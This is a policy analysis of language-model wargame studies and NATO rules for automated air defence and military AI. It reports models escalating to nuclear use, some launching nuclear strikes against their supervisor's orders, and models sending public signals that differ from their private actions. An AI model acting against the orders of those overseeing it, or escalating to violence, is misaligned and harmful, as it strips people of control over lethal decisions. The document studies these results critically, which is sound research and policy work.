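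All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. The most escalatory model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback, which developers use to make a model's answers more acceptable. No sensible government would take advice from that version, and all five models are now several generations old.

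The problem persisted in later models. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which work through a question before answering. According to Fujimoto and Benz, stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and in some simulations models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

Elbaum and Panter asked whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. First they lowered the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. Cutting it from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. They then restored the original temperature and changed the instructions. Asking the model to think about balancing its goals against the risk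 of unwanted reactions reduced the score by 28 per cent. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate reduced the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times in the ten original runs. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

The experiment is too narrow to support Elbaum and Panter's conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. It covers one small model and one scenario, and even the best version still escalated over the 14 days. The most effective instruction also told the model to look for ways to de-escalate, so the result shows that the model follows instructions, not that it has better judgement. An officer who asked for bold options might push it just as far towards escalation. The experiment does show that an escalation score depends partly on settings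 and wording, so it is risky to call any model escalatory without saying how the researchers set it up.

Less escalation can also lead to a worse outcome. *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared an AI version of the US National Security Council with a human one. The human council decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of small islands, but it escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told Beijing that its attack on an American satellite was an act of war, and China backed down. In the simulation with the AI council, which was more cautious, China invaded Taiwan.

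One crisis of each kind is weak evidence, since the same people might have played China differently on another day. But Elbaum and Panter's scoring system would not detect this kind of failure because, as they acknowledge, it does not measure whether a country achieves its goals. A model could therefore earn a low score by failing to deter an invasion.

### Nuclear crises between models in 2026

Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Their developers have since replaced all three models. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ.

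The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given descriptions of them in words, without numbers showing which were more extreme. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one to simulate an accident. It informed only the side that had the accident, so the action looked like a deliberate attack to the opponent.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached four levels of escalation.

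| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures in the last column come from only three cases. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. The figures for tactical nuclear weapons are more worrying because all three models used them in most of their games.

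No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, because every game ended with a winner, usually by knockout, so giving ground was likely to bring a model closer to defeat. A real leader who gives up a disputed province to avoid a nuclear war still has a country.

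Twelve of the games had a deadline, and the other nine could last up to 40 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than nuclear posturing and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Claude typically went as far as threatening a strategic strike, whether or not there was a deadline.

GPT-5.2's opponents had come to predict restraint from it. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini then predicted that it would stop at a conventional mobilisation. Instead, GPT-5.2 ordered a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. American leaders similarly recognised the danger but failed to act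 on it before China entered the Korean War.

### Why the results differ

The human teams in Lin-Greenberg's games avoided strikes after losing a drone and limited them after losing a crew, while Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most games. This contrast doesn't establish that models are more reckless than people, because the two studies differ in almost everything else. Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to a single incident, while Payne's models fought for territory over many turns against an opponent that was also trying to win. A fair comparison needs people and models to play the same game. Payne cites one such comparison, a crisis between the United States and China in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. The National Security Institute's game produced the opposite result.

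The available choices also matter. Lin-Greenberg's teams wrote their own plans, so they could combine a protest at the United Nations with fighter escorts and a warning about future incidents. A model that must pick from a list cannot choose a compromise the researchers left out. It may also infer from a list with several kinds of nuclear attack that it is playing a game in which players use them. This can't fully explain Payne's results, since his list also included eight ways to back down.

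Wording affects models in ways that would be odd in a human adviser. Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 geopolitical scenarios and found that the models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. Elbaum and Panter report that the models also differed sharply, with a small version of Llama 3.1 escalating far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A headquarters that switched AI suppliers could therefore unintentionally change the advice it gets in a crisis.

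Lin-Greenberg warns that the low stakes and compressed timelines of wargames may make human players more willing to take risks than they would be in a real crisis, although players also know they might one day face a similar decision. A model has no career, family or city to lose. Whether it avoids nuclear war depends on its training and instructions, and in Payne's games the instructions were to win a contest.

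Running more simulations only partly makes up for small samples. Ten runs of Mistral-7B show how consistently the model responds to a particular prompt, but they are closer to consulting one adviser ten times than to consulting ten advisers. The players in the human studies are different people, but there are so few of them that one forceful colonel can change a team's result.

The Atlantic Council workshop, by contrast, recorded what experts thought governments would do. Experts can draw on history and notice things that a game leaves out. They may also predict a calmer response than they would make themselves with 30 minutes to respond and four airmen dead. Their opinion deserves more weight where it agrees with observed choices. The workshop, Lin-Greenberg's experiments and RAND's game all found that people respond strongly to casualties, which makes this the best-supported finding about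 human decision-makers in these studies.

### What the studies show about speed

The evidence on speed is much thinner, because none of these studies gave similar players the same crisis at different speeds.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Nothing; one game | Machine speed on all sides |
| Lin-Greenberg | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | 30 minutes for every team |
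| Kunertova | The response under discussion | A fast attack, judged by experts |
| Rivera and colleagues | The model and the opening situation | One round per simulated day |
| Elbaum and Panter | Temperature and instructions | One round per simulated day |
| Payne | The model and the scenario | A turn limit in 12 of 21 games |

Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think about each one. A player who knows the game ends on turn 20 knows that nobody can retaliate after that, which makes an attack on the last turn more attractive however long the player has to consider it. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadlines' effect from the other details of the scenarios they appeared in. His results are relevant to a leader who faces certain defeat by a known date, but they don't show what happens when a missile warning leaves five minutes for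 checking instead of 20.

A direct test would give teams of officers the same ambiguous warning, let half of the teams check it for five minutes and the other half for 20, and count how many ordered an attack because of a false alarm. Some teams in each half could also use a decision-support system, to test whether software makes up for the lost time. Such a test would need far more participants than Lin-Greenberg's 28. If the true error rates were 12.1 per cent with five minutes and 2.7 per cent with 20, as in the invented example of missile warnings, researchers would need about 118 teams in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With four officers to a team, that is more than 900 officers, even without testing the software.

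Testing two automated systems against each other would take fewer people, but neither Russia nor NATO is likely to hand over the software it would use in a crisis. Until someone runs such tests, the claim that faster decisions cause escalation rests on a single RAND wargame, expert judgement and accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns.

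## Why might allies need common standards?

A single government with five minutes to check a warning can at least decide for itself, but any of NATO's 32 governments can block a decision of the North Atlantic Council. According to NATO (2026), the Council met on 12 August 2026 to discuss airspace violations in Poland and Romania that had already happened. The Geran in the earlier example reaches its target ten minutes after radar detects it, which is less time than 32 ambassadors would need to speak for 20 seconds each.

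The allies therefore have to make some decisions about force before an attack begins, and they need common rules for those decisions because their defences are connected. Separate national rules could be enough if each country defended its own airspace, but Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets of their own. According to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*, a Turkish F-16 unit took over from a Portuguese one at Ämari in Estonia on 31 July 2026, as part of a NATO system that combines aircraft, ground-based weapons, sensors and command structures. A Turkish pilot might act on a track from a Latvian radar and an order from NATO's air operations centre in Germany. If the pilot shoots down a Russian aircraft, Russia could retaliate against any of these countries, and the promise of mutual defence would draw in the rest of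 the alliance.

This concern predates Russia's current drones. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) warned that countries fighting together want a say in how they fight and would lose it if machines did the fighting. Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) added that AI could strain joint decisions on the use of force by speeding up war. Even without AI, a jet engine on an attacking drone shortens the time defenders have to decide. But a drone that can withstand jamming also leaves them fewer options short of shooting it down. If defenders automate their response, software settings replace decisions that officers from several countries used to discuss.

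Allies already attach national restrictions, known as caveats, to the forces they lend NATO. Tidey (2025), in *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?*, explains that one country may let its pilots shoot based on a radar reading while another requires visual confirmation. Jozwiak (2025), in *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes*, describes a hypothetical case in which Italian jets over Poland need approval from Rome. Depending on the agreement, that approval could come from a military chief, the defence minister or the prime minister.

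NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in October 2025 that caveats "are holding us back". Yet NATO officials said that caveats had caused no problem the month before, when nearly 20 drones entered Poland. There is little public evidence that conflicting rules have let a drone through, so the case for common rules rests mainly on what would happen in a faster or larger attack.

### What allies could standardize

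Allies could agree on four quite different things, and progress on one does not bring progress on the others.

| What to standardize | Question it settles | Example: a drone approaching a fuel depot |
|---|---|---|
| Data formats | Can one ally's system read another's data? | A Polish radar track appears in the right place on a German screen |
| Testing and assurance | How far can an ally trust the output? | Both countries know how often the software mistakes light aircraft for drones |
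| Authority thresholds | Who or what may approve a use of force, and under which conditions? | An operator must approve the shot, or software may fire inside a set area |
| Response triggers | Which event calls for which response? | Defenders shoot down any armed drone within 20 kilometres of the depot |

NATO's experience with standards is mostly in data formats, and testing is harder to standardise. In Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI*, Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, warns that two allies might train models on different satellite images, label objects differently, and send conflicting reports to the same commander. Suppose one model gives an 80 per cent chance that a convoy is carrying missile launchers, and the other gives 40 per cent. If tests show that the first model is right only half the time when it reports 80 per cent,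 the two reports nearly agree. Without the tests, the commander cannot know this. Lynch expects the next three years to determine whether allies get common rules for training, documenting and evaluating such models.

Even with perfect data and thorough testing, governments would set different authority thresholds because they weigh mistakes differently. Let p be the probability that an object is an armed attacker, L the loss if it gets through, and M the loss if the defenders shoot at something harmless. Shooting has the lower expected loss if pL is greater than (1 − p)M, or equivalently if p is greater than M/(L + M). A government that puts L at 10 and M at 1 should shoot once p passes about 9 per cent, while one that puts both at 10 should wait until p passes 50 per cent. If both correctly put the probability for the same track at 30 per cent, the first would shoot and the second would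 wait.

Allies can agree on what should trigger a response without settling who approves it. They may all agree that a drone near a depot should be brought down, but the operator may still have to wait for a minister's approval. An officer may also have full authority to shoot but no guidance on when to use it.

### One engagement under three rules

Oktenli (2026), an independent researcher in Washington, argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act. The paper imagines three allies operating one kill chain. Ally A requires a person to authorise each engagement. Ally B allows autonomous engagement in a pre-approved area. Ally C treats the same action as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation.

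In a hypothetical example of how the rules conflict, A's radar detects an object near the border, and A's software rates it 85 per cent likely to be an attack drone. An officer from C is running the network that night and has set it to pass on anything rated above 80 per cent, so it sends the track to the nearest missile battery, which belongs to B. The object is inside B's approved area, so the battery fires five seconds after detection. A's operator, who needs 20 seconds to identify a target and approve a shot, is still studying the screen. The missile destroys a Russian border patrol aircraft with two people on board.

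B's rule allowed the shot. A's radar began the engagement, but A's rule would have forbidden the shot without an operator's approval. C's rule would have allowed it even outside B's approved area. Nobody chose which of the three rules to apply; that depended on which battery was nearest. If each ally supplied a third of the batteries and the nearest one always fired, two thirds of the shots would be fired without the approval that A considers essential.

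Oktenli names three candidates for responsibility: the state whose weapon fired (B), the state whose sensors and data prompted the shot (A), and the commander from C whose network settings fixed the threshold. Each has a defence. B followed its own rules and relied on A's data. A supplied a probability and never authorised anything. C's officer chose a number but neither classified the target nor fired at it. Causation doesn't single out one of them either, because the crew would have survived without A's track, without B's battery or with a threshold of 90 per cent. NATO's reliance on each member's own law works well when each country acts separately, but here three countries contributed to a single action.

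Moscow would have little reason to care which of the three rules applied. Oktenli uses the term escalation through diffusion for the danger that one member's permissive threshold commits the whole coalition to consequences its cautious members never authorised. His earlier essay in Global Security Review, *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), applies the idea to the United States, which could inherit "an escalation decision it never made" when an ally's system fires.

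Oktenli argues against relying on the coalition's commander to resolve such conflicts, because autonomous systems are meant to run faster than a commander can decide. That is true of the individual shot, but C's officer made a decision earlier in the evening by setting the threshold at 80 per cent. Allies could agree in advance that this officer's settings bind everyone and that the officer's superiors answer for them. However, a commander can't override a caveat that A has placed on its own radar or weapons.

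The collision is also less inevitable than Oktenli suggests. A could share its tracks on condition that a person approves before any battery fires on them. He accepts that this is not yet a crisis, and it will become one only if allies remove such national checks to act faster.

### The strictest rule as the default

Oktenli proposes that each state declare its authority threshold in machine-readable form before it joins a shared autonomous system. The system would apply the strictest declared threshold by default and log which threshold it applied at the moment of action. Allies would also rehearse disagreements over thresholds in their exercises.

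In the example, B's battery would have waited for A's operator, who might have noticed that the object was flying too slowly for an attack drone. The declarations would also reveal differences that are hard to see in a shared text. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that not all countries interpret the rules of engagement as broadly as Poland does.

It is not always obvious which rule is strictest. The first row below follows Oktenli's example, and the other two are invented.

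| Condition | Ally A | Ally B | Ally C | Shared system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a shot? | A person, each time | Software, in an approved area | Software, in self-defence | A person, each time |
| What identifies the target? | Radar | Radar and camera | Radar | Radar and camera |
| How far from the border? | Any distance | At least 5 km | At least 10 km | At least 10 km |

A is strictest about approval, B about identification and C about distance. A system that takes the strictest answer in each row follows a combined rule that none of the three governments chose and that is slower than any of their own. Adding a fourth ally can tighten this rule but not loosen it.

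Whether the result is too slow depends on who has to approve the interception. In the earlier example of 60 drones arriving in 200 seconds, four unaided crews had time for only 40. With software that cut each decision to four seconds, they would have time for 200, so a rule that requires an operator's approval could still work. But if A's rule requires a minister's approval and the phone call takes three minutes, only 20 seconds remain for the interception.

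The log would help investigators, but it would not settle who is responsible. Allies could agree that the state whose threshold the system applied is responsible for the result. But under a strictest-rule default, that state would usually be the most cautious ally. If A's operator mistakenly approved a shot, A would be responsible for B's missile, which would give A a reason to loosen its rule or leave the network.

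NATO is already working on rules that software can read. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future capabilities, says its Next Generation Targeting programme will feed rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds into an automated targeting system. It expects the programme to cut the time from information to decision by more than half. These are still plans, and putting one set of rules into software is easier than choosing among the rules of 32 member countries.

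### Agreed triggers and advance permission

Kunertova is concerned with the opposite danger, "decision paralysis". Her Atlantic Council study recommends that allies agree on response triggers and predelegate authority, which means giving a lower commander, or a system within set limits, advance permission to act in a crisis. Hart (2025), a retired British air vice-marshal, also calls for predelegation in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*. Hart expects a war with an equal opponent to require hundreds of strikes a day, more than NATO's current targeting process can handle.

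NATO has since tried predelegation in the Baltic. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* reports that NATO's fighter patrols there had not fired in 22 years until 19 May 2026, when a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia. A French Rafale shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. Four days later, European Pravda (2026), citing Politico, reported that some allies were complaining about a patchwork of national rules. Iranian missile launches towards Turkey earlier in the year had made the matter more urgent.

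At the Ankara summit in July, NATO turned its Baltic air policing patrols into an air defence mission. European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026) reports that shooting down a drone no longer requires political consultation. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, described the new procedure in remarks carried by RFE/RL (2026). The command centre gives the order, and the object is first identified, for example by radar, before the pilot identifies it by eye. The pilot can fire once it is clear that damage on the ground will be small or avoidable. In mid-September, Italian jets on the new mission shot down a drone over Lithuania that was probably Russian, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026).

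The Baltic case shows that allies can agree to predelegate authority to fire, but it is weaker evidence that doing so works better. The French and Romanian pilots fired under the old rules. Pevkur promised faster responses but would not discuss the details. Großwald notes that countries can still attach caveats to the use of their own jets. The change also gives authority to people, and a pilot still has to look at the target. An AI-enabled battery with the same permission would use a classifier to identify the target instead.

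Consultation might have added little in May and June. Both drones were Ukrainian and had strayed off course, and shooting them down killed no one. Consultation can add more when the aircraft is crewed. If letting an attacker through is counted as a harm of 10 and killing an innocent crew as a harm of 190, the formula above gives a threshold of 95 per cent certainty before firing. A minister can contribute information that radar cannot provide, such as that the Russian government has just apologised for a navigation error.

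The two remedies differ in when a government can refuse. Oktenli's default lets a government insist on its own rule during the engagement, while under Kunertova's triggers it has to object when the allies negotiate them. For example, the allies might agree in March that any large drone attack will trigger a strike on the launch site. If sixty drones cross the border in November, during ceasefire talks, and nobody has withdrawn the permission, a commander can correctly follow it and wreck the talks without any government having decided to do so. Hill, NATO's former legal adviser, expected some allies to fear this loss of political control.

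The remedies also conflict directly. If A refuses to predelegate, Oktenli's default keeps the whole network waiting for A's operator. Kunertova's approach needs A's consent first, and she does not settle questions that would make a trigger hard to write, such as whether poisoning an adversary's data counts as an offensive cyber operation. She also wants NATO to hold to its red lines when an attacker claims to have lost control of its drones. That would stop Russia from using accidents as an excuse, but a real accident would set off the same response.

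Allies could combine the two approaches. They could predelegate the interception of uncrewed aircraft over allied territory, where a mistake usually destroys only a machine, and give each permission an expiry date so that governments have to renew it. They could apply the strictest national rule to crewed aircraft and to anything across the border. This arrangement would have saved the border patrol aircraft only if the software could tell that it had a crew, so allies would have to treat an aircraft as crewed whenever its classification was in doubt.

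### Objections to common thresholds

An adversary who knew that the strictest rule applied everywhere could exploit it. Russia could send enough decoys to overwhelm the operators, or fly a crewed aircraft close to its drones so that the stricter rule applied to all of them. The Global Security Review essay points out that attackers can also exploit differences between national rules. An attacker can send a drone towards one ally's systems and then another's, and use the responses to learn where the alliance hesitates. A common rule removes those differences, but it doesn't help against a mass attack if it makes every ally respond too slowly. Allies could add an emergency setting that allows automatic fire once more than 20 drones arrive together. Russia could then trigger that setting with 21 cheap decoys, which is a good reason to exclude crewed aircraft from automatic fire.

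Publishing thresholds could also weaken deterrence. Jozwiak notes that NATO keeps its rules of engagement secret so that enemies have to guess. If Russia knew that defenders left drones alone until they were 20 kilometres inside the border, it could send them 19 kilometres in without drawing a response. Kunertova wants to leave precise thresholds and responses undisclosed for this reason, while the Global Security Review essay recommends that allies publish standardized declarations of what their systems may do.

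Most of this disagreement disappears if governments declare their thresholds to one another but not to the public. A shared system can use the declarations without Moscow seeing them. In Politico's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), Lungescu asks for "greater clarity" about national limits so that NATO's commander can deploy forces, which a classified database could provide. However, Morgan and colleagues recommended stating one's own thresholds plainly, because an adversary can cross a hidden one without meaning to. NATO could announce that it will shoot down armed drones over its territory while concealing how certain its software must be before it fires. That level of certainty would not stay secret forever, since every drone that the defenders shoot down or ignore gives Russia another clue.

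Standards can also go out of date before everyone has adopted them. Russia's V2U drone, for example, lost its modem within about four months. In The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the charity Dignitas Ukraine, argues that old military standards may no longer apply and that everything has to be constantly adjustable. Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official responsible for digital strategy, suggests that the alliance, which has some 2,000 standards, could eventually invest less in specific standards and more in AI that translates between them.

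Translation would work for data formats, where a Polish and a German system describe the same track differently, but it can't reconcile a government that wants to shoot with one that wants to wait. Authority thresholds should also go out of date more slowly than equipment standards, because a rule that a person must approve each shot at a crewed aircraft doesn't depend on which modem the enemy uses. Numerical thresholds need more frequent review. When A updates its classifier, 80 per cent may no longer mean what it did a week earlier, so allies would have to retest the software before relying on the old setting. A machine-readable format at least lets a country change its number without renegotiating the whole standard.

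Perhaps the allies should not try to include all 32 members. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of insisting on a very strict rule, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a group of three. Real governments influence one another, but the calculation shows how quickly a group can become restricted as it grows if its strictest member's rule applies to everyone by default. NATO already has smaller groups for equipment. NATO (2026) announced in October that Bulgaria would join a project on defences against low-level air threats.

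Even a small group of close allies has not yet settled who has authority over shared autonomous systems. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, tested about thirty autonomous capabilities in February 2026, and the three navies had controlled one another's autonomous systems in earlier exercises. Yet according to a Global Security Review essay, the partners still lack a clear and reliable statement of one another's engagement rules. The essay proposes a common, tested procedure for halting any coalition system, whichever country owns it. That would be a modest first agreement, since countries can agree on how to stop a weapon even if they disagree about when it may fire.

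A small group's decisions can also endanger other allies, because Russia may retaliate against a NATO member that never joined the group. The Baltic mission avoids part of this problem because the whole alliance agreed to its rule, but the rule applies in only one region, which creates a different problem at that region's edge. A drone that flies from Lithuania into Poland leaves the mission's area and enters the airspace of a government that has promised to shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission, according to Defense One (2025).

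## What have the allies agreed, and where do they differ?

Unlike most allied agreements, the one on the Baltic air defence mission specifies who may order a pilot to fire. Most of the others either state values that any member could accept or set technical formats, and few make anyone responsible for checking compliance. Since the allies wrote the main texts, the US and many European governments have also come to disagree more about how much restraint military AI needs.

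### NATO's six principles

In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO committed itself and its members to six principles for every AI application they develop or consider deploying. Reliability, for example, requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within those uses throughout a system's life. An interceptor's use case might be shooting down propeller-driven drones below 3,000 metres in clear weather. If Russia starts sending jet-powered drones, the interceptor's owner has to define a new use case and test again. But the principle sets no minimum standard of performance, so one ally's interceptor might mistake one light aircraft in a thousand for a drone and another's one in fifty, and both governments could say they comply.

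Allies could certify AI systems nationally, because NATO's AI strategy accepts "NATO and/or national certification procedures". The strategy describes its principles as a baseline that does not override national commitments.

The wording on human control is similarly loose. The principle of responsibility calls for clear human responsibility and "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that also appears in the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. It does not require a person to approve each shot, so Oktenli's three hypothetical allies, who disagree on that point, could all accept it without changing their rules.

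In October 2022, NATO's defence ministers endorsed an Autonomy Implementation Plan, which applies the same approach to autonomous systems. They also set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. Its first task was to write a certification standard that companies and armed forces could use to check new AI projects against international law and NATO's values. NATO expected the standard by the end of 2023.

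The public summary of NATO's revised AI strategy, from July 2024, lists "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" among the results NATO hopes for, but doesn't mention a finished standard. NATO also says it needs a better understanding of which testers, laboratories and certification bodies exist. A shared certificate would save a lot of work. If ten countries each run the same three-month test on an interceptor, they do 30 months of testing on one product, and Russia may have replaced the drone the interceptor was meant to stop before the last country finishes.

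The revised strategy calls for "measurable steps" to bring AI into allied forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which NATO assigns each member targets for its forces and reviews progress. Reviewers could therefore notice that a country has bought too little AI, but the strategy gives them no comparable way to measure whether the AI it bought is safe.

### Technical agreements

NATO's STANAGs are more exact. STANAG 4586 covers the ground stations that control drones and defines five levels of cooperation. An ally receives a drone's data second-hand at level 1 and directly at level 2. It controls the camera or other payload at level 3, flies the drone at level 4, and also launches and lands it at level 5. STANAG 5516 defines the messages on Link 16, a radio network on which fighters, ships and missile batteries exchange tracks.

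With these standards, a Norwegian crew could take over a Spanish drone in flight and send the drone's sensor data to an Italian jet. The standards don't specify the confidence level a classifier must reach before the jet fires, or whether Spain's caveats still apply once Norwegians are flying the drone.

The United States and Britain took a quicker route in 2026 by signing a joint declaration on common data standards for counter-drone equipment. According to C-UAS Hub's *US and UK sign declaration to standardize counter-drone data systems*, the standards will apply to products entering a marketplace run by an American task force, JIATF-401. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, planned to bring in five more countries within weeks and to let up to 25 countries buy from the marketplace by the summer.

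This gives companies a commercial reason to comply, which a STANAG does not. But Americans manage the marketplace, and Driscoll also presented the deal as a way to streamline US arms exports. A Danish manufacturer may have to follow a standard that its own government had little influence over.

### The European Union's rules

The AI Act exempts only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If police borrow an army's image-recognition system to watch a football crowd, the Act applies to that use. It leaves each government to write its own rules for purely military systems.

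The regulation behind the European Defence Fund goes further, but only for applicants to the Fund. It bars the Fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that offer no possibility of "meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. Applicants assess their own proposals for ethical problems, and the European Commission then screens them. The regulation explicitly allows funding for defensive countermeasures, and a government can still pay for an excluded weapon from its own budget.

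The European Defence Agency, which helps EU members cooperate on defence, published the most detailed European text on testing, a white paper called *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). The paper offers "food for thought" to defence ministries and industry. Ten of its sixteen listed authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. Its 14 recommendations include a European repository of AI risks in defence, a common way to evaluate generative AI, and a plan for managing standards.

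The white paper also recommends a gradual move towards runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system while it operates as well as testing it beforehand. On a drone interceptor, for example, a separate program might cancel the attack if the target's speed suddenly no longer matches a drone's. This suits weapons whose targets change every few months, because earlier tests can't cover drones that don't exist yet. But the monitor also needs testing, and it may have only half a second to act.

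| Agreement | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles and Autonomy Implementation Plan | NATO and its members, as a political commitment | Mostly the members themselves |
| Review board's certification standard | Nobody, unless members adopt it | Unsettled |
| STANAGs 4586 and 5516 | Countries that ratify them | Each country reports its own progress |
| US-UK declaration | The two defence ministries and, in practice, sellers in the marketplace | The marketplace's managers |
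| EU AI Act | Users and makers of systems that are not exclusively military | Mainly national authorities |
| European Defence Fund's condition | Projects that seek its money | European Commission |
| European Defence Agency's white paper | Nobody | Nobody |

### Human judgment or human control

The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the phrase Europeans favour, "meaningful human control", sound alike, but neither has an agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that its phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the Pentagon's policy does not contain the words "human in the loop".

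The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) relies on procedure rather than a fixed level of control. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, including cyber weapons and supervised batteries that protect a staffed base from a saturation attack. The directive aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and an official can pursue that aim without watching any individual shot.

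The two phrases differ most when time passes between a person's decision and the attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has broken up. At 30 km/h, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of more than 300 square kilometres that may also contain other tanks, tractors and ambulances. The commander exercised judgment at launch, but it is much harder to argue that anyone still controls which vehicle the swarm hits.

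The table applies the 2023 directive and the Fund's condition to three invented weapons.

| Weapon | US directive | European Defence Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Battery that shoots at drones around a staffed base unless a supervisor stops it | No senior review needed | Eligible |
| Munition that searches an area for tanks and attacks without asking | Possible after senior review | Doubtful |
| Munition that attacks one tank an operator has selected | No senior review needed | Eligible |

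The second weapon's eligibility depends on what counts as meaningful control and whether an attack on a crewed tank is a strike "against humans". The two sides differ much less over shooting down drones, the most urgent task on the eastern flank.

The disagreement isn't simply between the two sides of the Atlantic either. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes a British policy document that requires "appropriate human oversight", while wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Forty-two states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement to UN talks in September 2025. The European Parliament called in 2018 for a treaty against weapons without such control, but its resolutions don't bind any army.

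America's position may be changing. President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, due by 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed revision could put allies as well as American troops at risk. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm.

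The Senate bill would write the requirement for human judgment into law, giving allies something steadier to rely on than a directive the Pentagon reviews every year. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, which might eventually produce the evidence on failures that allies lack.

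### The American case for speed

Hegseth signed the Pentagon's new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It calls for the newest commercial models to reach American forces within 30 days of public release. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave entirely as its makers intended. The Arms Control Association reports that the strategy requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implies that the Pentagon will reconsider its earlier restraints.

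President Trump made a fuller argument for faster adoption in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He argued that competitors are already deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, while bureaucracy has kept the best tools from American forces. He also argued that faster adoption would protect troops and allow more precise operations that harm fewer civilians. The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and gives them 120 days to update their purchasing processes so that they can get new models from several suppliers quickly.

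Ukraine's late start on interceptors against jet drones supports part of this argument. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

Buying faster doesn't have to mean testing less, though. Suppose an interceptor takes 24 months to reach the troops, including three months of testing. Halving the other 21 months would save ten and a half months, compared with three from abolishing the tests.

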